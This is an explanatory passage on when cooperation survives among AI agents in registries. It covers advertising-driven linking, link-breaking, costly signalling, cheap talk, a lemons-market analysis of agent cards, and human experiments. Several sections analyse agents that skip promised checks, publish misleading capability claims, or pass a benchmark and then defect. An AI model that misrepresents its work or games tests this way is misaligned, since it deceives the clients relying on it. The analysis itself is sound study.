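At R_D = 2, the benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 equals the threshold, and the lone defector does as well as the cooperators around it. Above this value the threshold rises steeply, to 10 when defectors advertise 90 per cent as strongly as cooperators and to 100 at 99 per cent. When the two types advertise equally, links form at random and the population behaves like one in which everyone meets everyone.

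The model takes R_C and R_D as given. It doesn't explain why a defector would hold back from seeking partners when having more would earn it more, and the threshold depends entirely on that explanation.

### Stubborn searchers

Agents that ignore advertising spread some links evenly, which gives defectors partners they would otherwise have missed. Among cooperators, a lone defector now has p + (1 − p)R_D/R_C times as many partners as a cooperator does. Repeating the short argument with this number gives the condition for any p:

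(1 − p)b/c > R_C/(R_C − R_D).

Stubbornness, the share p of searches that ignore advertising, has the same effect as reducing the benefit from b to (1 − p)b. With b = 3, c = 1, R_C = 3 and R_D = 1, cooperation can survive only if p is below one half. If p is one quarter, the threshold for b/c rises from 1.5 to 2.

In this model, a population of sceptical searchers does worse than a credulous one because cooperators happen to advertise more intensively. A searcher that follows the advertising therefore finds cooperators more often than one that ignores it. If defectors advertised more, scepticism would protect the population from some of the damage, but it could not make cooperation advantageous.

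### Cooperation needs a head start

Passing the threshold does not mean that cooperation spreads from any starting point. Setting the two payoffs equal and solving for x gives the share that cooperators must exceed before theirs is the better strategy:

x = cR_D / [(R_C − R_D)((1 − p)b − c)].

With the usual numbers, and if no searches ignore advertising, the threshold is 1/(2 × 2), or 25 per cent. When cooperators' share is above the threshold, they earn more than defectors and their share grows until the defectors have gone, whereas below it they earn less and disappear. If a quarter of searches ignore advertising, the threshold rises to 40 per cent.

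In a large population of defectors, a lone cooperator attracts 60 partners when the average is 20. It helps all of them and gets nothing back, so it earns −60, and its strategy almost never spreads when payoffs strongly influence copying. It would lose less if it advertised less.

The advertising threshold therefore guarantees less than the network threshold. On a regular fixed network, b/c > k is enough for the share of cooperators to tend to rise from any level, and for a lone cooperator's strategy to take over the population more often than it would by chance. The advertising threshold guarantees only that full cooperation is stable against a few defectors. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators would have to advertise six times as strongly as defectors, instead of three times, to lower the barrier from 25 to 10 per cent.

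### Why the number of partners drops out

The payoff difference is proportional to k, so doubling every agent's partners doubles the cooperators' lead or deficit without changing its sign. This is because, when advertising creates the links, a cooperator's extra partners increase in proportion to k, as its costs do. On a fixed network, by contrast, the extra help that a cooperator gets from clustering stays the same as k rises.

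On a fixed network where each agent has 20 partners, the b/c threshold for cooperation is 20, so agents with b/c = 3 fall far short. If links follow advertising and cooperators advertise three times as strongly as defectors, the threshold is 1.5, and the same agents can sustain cooperation.

For agents with 20 partners, the advertising threshold is lower than the other threshold as long as defectors advertise less than 95 per cent as strongly as cooperators. For agents with four partners, defectors must advertise less than 75 per cent as strongly. A registry that encourages agents to take on many partners would therefore be bad for cooperation under one theory, but not necessarily under the other.

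This independence from *k* relies on adding up payoffs over partners. The same share of partners cooperate with cooperators and defectors, so a cooperator earns *by* − *c* per partner and a defector earns *by*. If operators copied the agent with the highest earnings per partner, defection would win at any *b*/*c* and any difference in advertising. The threshold can therefore apply only to a registry where having more partners makes an agent more likely to be copied.

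### Being seen and being copied

Popularity has another effect, which comparing average payoffs leaves out. If a random agent looks at a random neighbour and then decides whether to copy it, agents with many partners are considered for copying more often. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) uses this procedure in an earlier model where links of different types break at different rates.

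With 25 per cent cooperators and threefold advertising, a defector looks at a cooperator 37.5 per cent of the time, and a cooperator looks at a defector 12.5 per cent of the time. Both types earn the same at this point, but three agents switch to cooperating for every one that switches to defecting. If agents respond sharply to payoffs, a small payoff difference outweighs this bias and the barrier stays close to 25 per cent. If they respond weakly, cooperators can spread even while earning less than defectors.

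The bias favours whichever type advertises more, so it helps cooperators only when they advertise more than defectors. Defectors who advertised three times as strongly as cooperators would gain from it in the same way, on top of their higher payoffs.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues found that cooperation flourished under weak selection in cases where their formula ruled it out, and that the formula was more accurate under strong selection. They attribute the discrepancy to the finite population and to approximations in their treatment of links. Unequal exposure may contribute too, since cooperators in their model can also end up with more partners. In the theory of fixed networks, by contrast, the formulas are exact only when selection is weak.

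### When links change slowly

The derivation holds only if every agent has the number of partners that fits its current strategy. Take the cooperator in the table that has 30 partners, three quarters of them cooperators, and earns 37.5. If it starts to defect, it keeps the 30 it was giving up to cooperate, and its payoff jumps to 67.5. Its payoff falls to 22.5 only once its links have broken and it has attracted fewer replacements, leaving it with 10 partners. If links change quickly, this happens before other agents have reason to copy it. If links change slowly, the defector benefits for a long time from the links it made as a cooperator, and other agents see its high payoff.

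The number of partners per agent, k, doesn't change the threshold, but a large k makes it harder for links to change fast enough for the threshold to apply. Suppose, as in the scheme of Wu, Zhou and colleagues, that each step either gives one agent the chance to change strategy or picks one link, and that the chosen link always breaks. If one step in a hundred is for strategies and agents have 20 partners, each link breaks about ten times between an agent's chances to change strategy. If agents have 200 partners, each link breaks about once. In Wu, Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the formula worked when strategies changed rarely and failed when they changed often.

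How fast links must change for the fast-link theory to hold seems to depend on the details of the model. In Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak's *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* (2006), which has its own rules for links, the theory held over a wider range of speeds than its derivation would suggest. In simulations with 100 agents, the change from fast-link to static behaviour occurred almost entirely within a tenfold range of the ratio between the speeds of link change and strategy change.

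Other researchers have reported that cooperation does best at an intermediate speed, with no simple threshold. In *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022) built a common framework for such models and found either a threshold in speed or an intermediate range of speeds at which defection does best, depending on their assumptions. They suspect that many such effects of speed arise because the runs are short. Laboratory experiments typically last tens of rounds, whereas much of the theory describes the long run.

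Slow or random changes in partners need not destroy network reciprocity, either. In *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) let the network switch between two structures regardless of anyone's behaviour. In each structure, half the agents form a star around one hub, the other half are all connected to each other, and a single link joins the halves. The halves swap roles at every switch. Selection counts as favouring cooperation if a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a lone defector. In a sizeable population that stays on either structure, this never happens, however large the benefit of cooperation. When each agent updates about once between switches, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 7 is enough. The model assumes that selection is weak and that agents copy neighbours in proportion to fitness, so the result is closer to the theory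 of fixed networks than to advertising.

### Cutting bad links

Before anyone modelled advertising, theorists had found that cooperation benefits when agents can drop partners. In the model of Pacheco and colleagues, both the making and the breaking of links depend on type. Two agents form a link at a rate equal to the product of their eagerness to find partners, and each type of link has its own average lifetime. When links change fast, a certain fraction of the possible links of each type is active at any moment. Let r be the proportion by which this fraction is lower for mixed pairs than for pairs of cooperators. Cooperation is stable if

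r > c/b.

The advertising threshold is a special case. Under advertising, the fraction of active links between two types is proportional to the product of their intensities, which is R_C² for two cooperators and R_C R_D for a mixed pair. This gives r = 1 − R_D/R_C, so r > c/b is the condition derived above, and the barrier is also the same.

Pacheco and colleagues interpret the result as a change of game. Multiplying each payoff by the frequency of the link turns the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, R_C = 3 and R_D = 1 into this:

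| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 × 9 = 18 | −1 × 3 = −3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 |

An agent now does better to cooperate among cooperators and to defect among defectors. This is a coordination game, and the 25 per cent barrier is the share at which the two strategies do equally well. In their review *Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* (2007), Gross and Blasius call the loss of links that follows selfish behaviour "topological punishment" of the defector.

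Breaking links selectively can lower the threshold exactly as much as advertising does. In the model of Wu, Zhou and colleagues, searchers pick new partners at random, and the types differ only in how easily their links break. If mixed links are m times as likely to break as links between cooperators, their calculation, applied to the donation game, gives the condition b/c > m/(m − 1). When mixed links are three times as likely to break, the threshold is 1.5, the same as with threefold advertising.

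But cutting links and advertising produce different networks. Suppose half the agents cooperate and links involving a defector break three times as easily as links between cooperators. Then 75 per cent of a cooperator's partners cooperate, compared with 50 per cent of a defector's. Under threefold advertising, the figure is 75 per cent for both. Cutting sorts agents by behaviour, so it can give cooperators an advantage even when agents judge success per partner. In this example, cooperators are ahead if b/c exceeds 4, but they lose that lead when nearly everyone cooperates, because nearly all of a defector's partners then cooperate too.

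In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006), an agent linked to a defector is dissatisfied and tries to move the link to one of that defector's other partners, chosen at random. The idea is that defectors also seek out cooperators, so their partners are worth trying. When two linked agents disagree about keeping the link, the one with the higher payoff is more likely to decide.

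Santos and colleagues modelled 1,000 agents with an average of 30 partners each and b/c = 2. With fixed links, the b/c threshold would have been 30. Cooperators died out when links changed slowly, but they eliminated the defectors once links changed more than about four times as fast as strategies. The necessary speed rose steadily as the average number of partners increased from 10 to 40, because agents had more links to move. Near the critical speed, the few surviving cooperators attracted so many links that they became hubs.

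These agents need to learn a partner's behaviour within a few dealings, or they would not know which links to move. A registry client that cannot tell whether a supplier skipped its checks cannot choose links this way. Searchers in the advertising model do not need to know how a partner behaves. Bara and colleagues observe that agents in active linking, the model of Pacheco and colleagues, have no preference for cooperators, and that an agent's own type determines how strongly it connects to everyone. The advertising model makes the same assumption, so the outcome depends entirely on the gap between R_C and R_D.

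Such gaps may not last if agents can adapt them. *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, a follow-up to the model of Santos and colleagues, let readiness to switch partners evolve together with strategy. Defectors became quicker than cooperators to switch, since nobody wanted to stay with them, and this kept cooperators from wiping them out. Cooperators tended to form long partnerships.

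### Agents that cooperate a little more or less

All these models allow only full cooperators and full defectors, but an agent might run half of its checks. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) lets the level of cooperation take any value from 0 to 1. The strength of a link adjusts immediately to the average of the two agents' levels. It is 1 between full cooperators, ½ between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between full defectors.

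With only the two extreme types, r is ½ and the threshold for b/c is 2. With gradual change, Russell and colleagues find that the transition comes at 3. The threshold is higher because a small increase in cooperation strengthens an agent's links only slightly. In a population where everyone cooperates at level x, an agent that raises its level by a tiny amount d strengthens each of its links by d/2. On each link, it gains (b − c)x × d/2 from the added strength but loses cdx by cooperating more. The agent therefore benefits only if (b − c)/2 > c, or b > 3c.

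The initial share of cooperators matters here too. Russell and colleagues prove that average cooperation does not fall if b is at least 3c and full cooperators initially make up between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c) of the population, with full defectors making up the rest. For b = 5c, the range is 25 to 75 per cent. The lower limit equals the threshold given by Pacheco and colleagues' formula for r = ½. Under these conditions, the agents converge on a common level of cooperation, which approaches 1 as they respond more strongly to payoffs.

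Without random variation, the population can never become more cooperative than its most cooperative initial member. When Russell and colleagues added small random changes to each agent's level of cooperation, a simulated population with b = 4c first converged and then drifted towards cooperation. On a complete network with fixed links, it moved towards defection under the same random changes.

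## Would cooperators have more reason to advertise than defectors?

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators meet the threshold only if they advertise more than 1.5 times as strongly as defectors. *Evolution of cooperation driven by active information spreading* fixes in advance how strongly each type advertises and assumes that advertising doesn't reduce payoffs. In a real registry, publishers decide how much effort to put into a listing, and presumably put in more when an extra partner is worth more to them.

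### What one more partner is worth

Suppose that a share q of the partners an agent gains by advertising cooperate. In each round of the donation game, one more link then brings a defector bq on average. It brings a cooperator the same bq, but the cooperator also pays c, so it is left with bq − c. This is an inference from the payoff table, not a published result. It assumes that advertising brings both types the same mix of partners, as it does in the advertising model. With b = 3 and c = 1, the values are:

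| Share of new partners that cooperate (q) | Value of a link to a defector | Value of a link to a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 |

A defector always gains c more from advertising than a cooperator does. If a quarter of new partners cooperate, a cooperator loses by advertising while a defector gains. A cooperator breaks even only when q, the share of new partners who cooperate, reaches c/b, which is one third here.

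When every partner cooperates, a link is worth 1.5 times as much to a defector as to a cooperator. Cooperators therefore have to advertise 1.5 times as much as defectors to reach the threshold, where their additional partners make up for their lower earnings from each. So cooperators need to advertise more than defectors, even though they have less to gain from it.

The same is true of ordinary sales. If suppliers charge the same fixed price per job, one that skips the checks earns c more per job than one that runs them, so it can afford to spend more on winning each customer.

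### When agents set their own intensity

Suppose first that advertising is free but has a maximum, such as filling in every keyword field. Defectors will advertise at the maximum as long as any of their new partners cooperate. Cooperators will do the same if q is above one third, and otherwise will advertise as little as they can. In both cases R_C is no higher than R_D, so no ratio of benefit to cost can sustain cooperation.

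Defectors also gain more than cooperators from small increases in advertising intensity. In the earlier example, with R_C = 3, R_D = 1 and 20 partners per agent, suppose nearly all agents are cooperators. An agent that raises its intensity by one gets 6.7 more partners, which are worth 20 to a defector and 13.3 to a cooperator. The population could resist defectors that advertise less than cooperators, but defectors have no reason to limit their advertising this way because they gain more from each increase.

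Advertising costs that rise with intensity don't favor cooperators either, if they are the same for everyone. Suppose that attracting twice as many partners costs four times as much. Each agent then does best to advertise in proportion to the value it gets from a link, so defectors would advertise 1.5 times as strongly as cooperators when all partners cooperate, and three times as strongly when half of them do. A limit on how many clients an agent can serve might even widen the gap, because defectors skip the checks and so have computing time for more clients.

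To reverse the incentive, either advertising has to cost defectors more than it costs cooperators, or partners have to stay longer with cooperators.

### Advertising that costs defectors more

Before counting the cost of winning a link, a defector earns c more from it than a cooperator does. Cooperators therefore have more reason to advertise if winning a link costs a defector over c more than it costs a cooperator. Suppose c = 1, and winning a link costs a cooperator 0.5 and a defector 1.6. If three quarters of new partners cooperate, the cooperator nets 0.75 per link and the defector nets 0.65. The cooperator would then earn more even if both had the same number of partners.

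A flat fee would deter cooperators more than defectors. If a registry charged 2.5 for each partner gained, cooperators would leave, because a partner is worth at most 2 to them. Defectors would pay as long as enough of their partners still cooperated. To favor cooperators, the fee would have to cost defectors more, but a registry that could identify defectors would have little need for a fee.

A guarantee can create such a difference without anyone knowing who the defectors are, provided it can be enforced. Suppose a supplier's listing promises to pay 5 to any client who finds an error that a proper check would have caught. If clients find such errors in 2 per cent of careful jobs and 30 per cent of careless ones, the promise costs a cooperator 0.1 per job and a defector 1.5, a difference of 1.4, which is larger than c. But if clients find errors in only 10 per cent of careless jobs, the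 difference falls to 0.4 and defectors again gain more from each client.

Biologists study such differences in costly signalling theory. *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* traces the theory to Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which Alan Grafen later refined. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and attracts predators. A weak bird cannot easily fake one, so peahens can treat the tail as evidence of a healthy mate.

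Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, applied the theory to helpful acts. In their model, group members differ in a hidden quality that makes them good or bad allies. Anyone can provide a benefit to the whole group, but doing so costs low-quality members more. Everyone then picks an ally at random from those who provided the benefit. If only high-quality members provide it and they make up 30 per cent of the group, each attracts 3.3 allies on average, for a total gain of 10 if an ally is worth 3. The signal is honest as long as it costs high-quality members less than 10 and low-quality members more than 10.

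The signal works only when high-quality members are neither too rare nor too common. Suppose a high-quality member loses 6 by signalling and any other member loses 15. If 10 per cent of the group are high-quality, a signaller would attract ten allies worth 30 in total, so everyone gains by signalling. If 60 per cent are high-quality, a signaller attracts allies worth only 5, so even high-quality members stop signalling. Honest signalling is possible when the share is between 20 and 50 per cent. In a registry, this suggests that a trustworthy-looking listing is most tempting to fake when trustworthy agents are scarce, since each listing then attracts more clients.

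Gintis and colleagues also show that sending the signal can do a high-quality sender no harm, or even benefit it. The signal stays honest because a low-quality sender would lose more than it gained by sending it. A registry therefore doesn't have to make advertising burdensome for cooperators.

This is hard to apply to cooperation because a capable defector is also a high-quality agent. It can pass a difficult benchmark as easily as a capable cooperator can, so evidence of skill can be hard for incompetent agents to fake without helping to distinguish cooperators from defectors.

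### Partners who leave defectors

So far, a link has lasted equally long whichever type of agent it joins. If partners leave defectors sooner, a defector collects b from each cooperating partner for a shorter time. Among cooperating partners, a link is then worth more to a cooperator if

(duration with a cooperator)/(duration with a defector) > b/(b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, if all new partners cooperate, cooperators have more reason to advertise than defectors only when links to cooperators last more than 1.5 times as long as links to defectors. If only half of new partners cooperate, links to cooperators must last more than three times as long. If a third or fewer cooperate, no difference in duration is enough, because a cooperator gains nothing from the average link.

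This is the condition for selective link-breaking, b/c > m/(m − 1), solved for m, the factor by which mixed links break more easily. Here it also determines the incentive to advertise. An agent's number of partners depends on how fast it gains them and how long it keeps them, so longer-lasting links can make up for weaker advertising. If both types advertise equally, a cooperator draws level with a lone defector when its links last 1.5 times as long as the defector's. If the defector advertises twice as strongly, the cooperator's links have to last three times as long.

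Link duration matters more when agents can choose how strongly to advertise. Suppose again that the cost of advertising rises with the square of the number of partners gained, and that nearly everyone cooperates. If links to cooperators last three times as long as links to defectors, a cooperator does best to advertise twice as strongly as a defector and ends up with six times as many partners. If they last only 1.2 times as long, a cooperator does best to advertise 20 per cent less than a defector and ends up with slightly fewer partners.

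The factor of 1.5 holds when each agent is linked to a small part of the population. In the model of Pacheco and colleagues, a pair whose link breaks can form a new one, and this happens quickly where most possible links already exist. If half of the possible links between cooperators are active, their formula raises the required factor from 1.5 to 2. They also consider the case where a link lasts in proportion to the average profit of the two agents it joins. In the donation game, a link between cooperators then lasts twice as long as a mixed link. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is enough in a sparse network, where the required factor is 1.5.

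Economists have a similar explanation for why heavy advertising can be a sign of quality. Satisfied buyers come back, so a firm recovers what it spent on attracting them only if its product is good. In a draft, Overgaard and a co-author (2005) removed repeat purchases from the analysis and found that, under fairly mild conditions, the high-quality firm then advertises less than the low-quality one. Similarly, in the donation game, a defector gains more from each new partner than a cooperator does, unless partners have time to leave.

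People leave defectors when they can see what their partners did. Bara and colleagues report that participants in experiments rarely broke links with cooperators, which partly explains why cooperators had more partners. In *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011), cooperators almost always proposed to continue with partners who had cooperated. In the first several rounds they very seldom did so with partners who had defected, but they became more forgiving once they had several cooperating partners. *Coevolutionary games* (2009), a review of models in which links and strategies change together, adds that defectors cannot build lasting ties when both partners have to agree.

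A registry client may take much longer to notice a defector. Suppose that after each task a client has a fixed chance of leaving any supplier, because its needs change or it finds a lower price. A defector's client also has some chance of discovering that the checks were skipped and leaving for that reason. To reach the required factor of 1.5, the chance of discovery must be at least half the chance of leaving for other reasons. If clients normally stay for 20 tasks, a discovery rate of 2.5 per cent per task is enough. If they normally stay for two tasks, it has to be 25 per cent. So even poor detection can favour cooperators in long relationships, but detection can't favour them in single jobs, because the client has no later tasks to take elsewhere.

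Cooperators may not always keep clients longer than defectors do. A cooperator that makes honest but visible mistakes also loses clients, and a capable defector may keep its clients longer if its omissions are hard to see.

### When advertising wins imitators

Advertising can also affect who copies whom. In Brede's (2013) model, described in *Costly Advertising and the Evolution of Cooperation*, each agent sits on a square grid and plays with its four neighbours, and advertising creates no links. When an agent considers changing strategy, it is more likely to look at a neighbour that advertises. It usually copies that neighbour if the neighbour earns more, but sometimes, by chance, it copies one that earns less. It copies the decision to advertise together with the strategy. Advertising reduces the payoffs of cooperators and defectors by the same amount.

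Advertising does not help cooperation in a population where everyone meets everyone. In Brede's simulations, an advertiser was four times as likely to be looked at as a non-advertiser. With the level of chance he chose, advertising spreads if it lowers the advertiser's payoff by less than about 0.14, on a scale where two cooperators get 1 each from their game. Defectors take over on either side of this threshold, but they advertise only below it.

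On the grid, advertising is worth more to cooperators. A cooperator that turns its neighbours into cooperators receives help from them, whereas a defector that turns its neighbours into defectors has nobody left to exploit. Cooperators therefore gain from advertising at prices that defectors cannot recover. Brede's measure of how hard the dilemma is, r, converts to a ratio of benefit to cost as b/c = 1 + 1/r. His simulations then give these results:

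| Cost of advertising | Who advertises near the survival limit | b/c above which cooperators survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | cooperators and defectors | 48 |
| 0.3 | cooperators | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | cooperators | 11.7 |
| 1 | nobody | 48 |

Without advertising, the threshold on the grid is 48, far above the static threshold of 4, because agents here update by pairwise comparison. A moderate price for advertising lowers the threshold from 48 to about 7, while a very low or very high price leaves it at 48.

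The three types that survive in the harder games can also replace one another in a cycle. For example, when the advertising cost is 0.3 and b/c is between about 23 and 50, advertising defectors invade advertising cooperators, and quiet defectors then displace the advertising defectors because they avoid that cost. Advertising cooperators then regain share from the quiet defectors. When b/c is lower, advertising defectors die out, leaving only advertising cooperators and quiet defectors. In that case, the gap between R_C and R_D that the advertising threshold assumes has evolved on its own.

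The result depends on agents sometimes copying a worse-off neighbour by chance. If they never did, advertising that lowers an agent's payoff would never be worthwhile. Advertising also helps cooperators much less when an agent can copy a neighbour's strategy without copying its decision to advertise. Brede notes that when defectors lose little enough by advertising, it can turn into an arms race that benefits nobody.

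In a registry too, a price that is equal for everyone can separate cooperators from defectors if advertising is worth more to cooperators. Gintis and colleagues also mention this version of costly signalling, in which the signal's benefits differ instead of its costs. But advertising is worth more to cooperators on Brede's grid for a reason that doesn't apply to registries. His cooperators make their existing neighbours more cooperative, while agents that gain partners through a registry draw on the same pool of partners whether they cooperate or defect. A uniform price can therefore drive cooperators out of a registry, even though it can drive out defectors on the grid.

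The grid could still be relevant if a well-promoted agent's own clients used it as a template. If competitors copied it instead, any resulting cooperators would help the competitors' clients.

### Claims that cost nothing

Much of what publishers write in an agent card is cheap talk, meaning claims that anyone can make freely and that bind nobody. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, asked whether such claims can help cooperation when agents meet only once and have no reputation. Before each donation game, both players can signal that they intend to cooperate, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

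There are four strategies. An unconditional cooperator signals and always cooperates. A conditional cooperator also signals, but cooperates only with partners that have signalled. A silent defector defects without signalling, while a false signaller promises to cooperate and then defects. Conditional cooperators and false signallers also incur a penalty for reasoning, because they have to deliberate, while the other two act on instinct.

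When everyone meets everyone, cheap talk cannot sustain cooperation if payoffs strongly influence which strategies are copied. Conditional cooperators can refuse to help silent defectors but cannot recognise false signallers. With b/c = 6 and no reasoning cost, false signallers take over. With a small reasoning cost, silent defectors eventually replace them, because deception brings no benefit once nobody trusts or cooperates. Song and colleagues found all four strategies in equal shares only when selection was so weak that payoffs hardly affected copying.

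The outcome changes on a grid. Song and colleagues used the same payoffs, neighbourhoods and level of chance as Brede, so cooperation would need a b/c of about 48 without signals. Their dilemma strength r converts to b/c in the same way, so r = 0.02 is a ratio of 51 and r = 0.2 is a ratio of 6. At 51, unconditional cooperators do best when the payoff deduction for reasoning is small but nonzero. At 6, the result depends heavily on the size of that deduction, which the next table gives on a scale where mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1.

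| Reasoning cost at b/c = 6 | Strategies in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | False signallers dominate |
| Small, up to about 0.14 | Conditional cooperators, silent defectors and false signallers |
| About 0.14 to 0.16 | All four |
| About 0.16 to 0.26 | Both types of cooperator and silent defectors |
| Above about 0.27 | Silent defectors dominate |

Cooperation survives through a cycle. Silent defectors exploit unconditional cooperators and spread among them. Conditional cooperators then displace the silent defectors, because they help one another and refuse to help agents that stay silent. Once few defectors are left nearby, unconditional cooperators displace the conditional ones, because they avoid the payoff penalty for reasoning. The cycle depends on the grid, which lets conditional cooperators form clusters. Without clusters, the reasoning penalty would eliminate them.

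Talk helps cooperators in this model partly because false signallers incur a reasoning cost that unconditional cooperators do not. In a registry, a publisher can write a misleading card once and use it for every client, with almost no extra effort per deal. That is closer to the top row of the table, where false signallers dominate. The model also uses a fixed grid, where agents signal to existing neighbours. If signals created the links, as advertising does in a registry, cooperators would lose the clusters on which the result depends.

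The four strategies are only half of those possible. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, a sequel by Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), includes all eight combinations of signalling or staying silent, helping signallers or not, and helping silent partners or not. When everyone meets everyone, defectors still dominate under strong selection. On the grid, cooperation does well down to a b/c of about 4.3 when reasoning reduces payoffs only slightly, compared with about 7.7 in the four-strategy model.

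A strategy called suspicious cooperation explains part of the improvement. A suspicious cooperator never signals, defects against anyone who does, and helps partners that stay silent. At b/c = 51 and a reasoning cost of 0.06, this strategy becomes part of the cycle. Suspicious cooperators invade unconditional cooperators, silent defectors invade suspicious cooperators, and conditional cooperators then reduce the number of silent defectors. Suspicious cooperators help one another without advertising, which is the reverse of what the advertising threshold requires of cooperators.

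At b/c = 6 and a reasoning cost of 0.1, false signallers exploit conditional cooperators and hold cooperation down, even though silent defectors keep displacing them. At a reasoning cost of 0.18, false signallers disappear and cooperation dominates. Above about 0.25, cooperation collapses because reading the signals is no longer worthwhile for conditional cooperators.

### Agent cards as a market for lemons

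Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies a related argument to A2A and MCP. The economist George Akerlof used the example of "lemons", or bad used cars, to show how hidden quality can ruin a market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and the price buyers will pay. Mittal points out that agent cards and tool listings have no field for how often a skill succeeds, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish the same description.

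His first theorem covers free claims that nobody checks. If one kind of description earned more trust than another, every agent would switch to it, and it would stop being informative. Clients would then treat all agents as average, an outcome economists call pooling. No agent would pay to become more reliable, because clients would not notice the difference. In the advertising model, agents with equally persuasive cards have equal intensities, so cooperators cannot meet the threshold.

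The second theorem applies costly signalling to reliability by adding a test that costs more for unreliable agents to pass than for reliable ones. If the test costs reliable agents nothing, clients can tell the two types apart when an unreliable agent would lose more by sustaining a false claim than it would gain. If the test costs reliable agents something, that cost must not exceed what they gain from being recognised.

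Mittal illustrates the theorems with a simulation in which agents succeed at 92 per cent of tasks if they have invested in reliability and 55 per cent if they have not. Half have invested at the start. When clients believe every claim, almost no agents still invest after a few rounds, and reliability falls to 55 per cent. When faking costs 1.5 times what it gains, about 58 per cent of agents invest, and clients get close to 92 per cent reliability because they can direct their work to those agents. These numbers come from assumed parameters, with no language model involved, and Mittal reports no measurements of a real agent network. The simulation confirms that the theorems work as derived, but it does not show how large the gains and costs are in practice.

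The argument also assumes that each provider knows how reliable its agent is. Mittal elsewhere describes the typical false claim as sincere: a language model confidently gives a wrong answer or claims a skill it lacks. The threat of a penalty does not deter an agent that expects to pass the test. The test could still reveal the agent's weakness, but it would not discourage the claim.

Mittal studies reliability, which only partly overlaps with cooperation. Becoming reliable resembles cooperating, since the agent gives up resources for its clients' benefit. But Mittal's test has the same weakness as a benchmark, because a capable defector can run all the checks during the test and skip them afterwards.

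If agents carried a record of past jobs, a defector could lose future business when clients caught it. Mittal estimates this loss from the chance of detection in each period, the extra earnings that come with a good reputation, and how much the agent values future income. If an agent values income in the next period at 90 per cent of income now, then under his formula, deception becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds about 11 per cent per period. This result holds only if the agent keeps its identity, because an agent that can re-register under a new name escapes most of the loss.

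## Does the threshold hold for people, language models and reinforcement learners?

The formula b/c > k describes agents that copy their neighbours and never look ahead. People and language models remember what a neighbour did, can guess what it will do next, and can change their behaviour even when they have nobody to copy. Reinforcement learners learn from their own payoffs. None of them follows the update rule behind the formula, so we cannot tell from the derivation alone whether the formula predicts their behaviour on a fixed network.

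### People on a ring

The best evidence for the rule comes from people. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) arranged players on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three players on either side, so that k was 2, 4 or 6. In every round, a player either did nothing or gave up 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. This is the donation game with b/c equal to 2, 4 or 6, except that a player has to treat all neighbours alike. After each round, players saw what each neighbour had done and earned, so they could copy a successful neighbour.

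In the first experiment, 109 students in a laboratory at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with k = 2 and b/c = 6. Players in seven groups kept the same positions on a ring throughout, while those in the other six changed places at random before each round. Cooperation held steady in the fixed groups but fell in the shuffled ones. Over the second half, it was significantly higher in the fixed groups (P = 0.04, where P is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one).

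For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online and tested all nine combinations of k and b/c on fixed rings. They ran four sessions per combination, each with about 24 players and 15 rounds. The ratio b/c exceeded k in only three combinations: 4 and 6 with two neighbours, and 6 with four. In those three, cooperation dropped at first and then levelled off, with no significant trend in the second half (P = 0.84). In the other six, cooperation kept falling (P = 0.03) and was lower in the final round than in the first three (P = 0.002). When b/c equalled k, final cooperation was lower than when b/c exceeded k, and not significantly different from when b/c was below k.

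Rand and colleagues also measured clustering by comparing the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours with the share among a defector's. As the theory predicts, the difference was clearly positive when b/c exceeded k and indistinguishable from zero otherwise. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators below the threshold, but not above it.

The three favourable combinations have higher ratios on average, 5.3 against 3.3 for the other six, so people might have cooperated more because cooperation was worth more. The differences remained when Rand and colleagues controlled for the ratio, although the difference in final-round cooperation was only just significant (P = 0.047). When they shuffled neighbours in the three favourable combinations, cooperation declined.

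The experiment supports a threshold near k but doesn't show exactly where it is. It tested only ratios of 2, 4 and 6, so a threshold of k + 1 would sort the nine combinations the same way. The threshold also depends on group size. By the formula for small populations, 24 players need a ratio above 2.2 when k = 2 and above 5.5 when k = 4. A ratio of 6 with four neighbours therefore only just exceeds the threshold, and it would not do so in a group of 20 or fewer. The sessions ranged from 15 to 34 players.

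People also change their minds for no visible reason, which breaks up clusters. Above the threshold, cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time. Rand and colleagues calculate that this rate of switching raises the threshold to 3.35 for k = 2 and 4.99 for k = 4. All three favourable combinations still exceed it. Below the threshold, such cooperators switched 14.1 per cent of the time. This higher rate might be a cause of the collapse, or a sensible response to a game in which cooperation was failing anyway.

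### Other ways to arrive at b/c > k

Players who keep the same neighbours can reward and punish them. Theorists call this direct reciprocity, and it works between two people, without a network or clusters. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses data from an earlier experiment with people, in which mutual cooperation in all 100 rounds would have earned a player 300 points. People who kept the same partner averaged 212 points, and those whose partners changed averaged 157.

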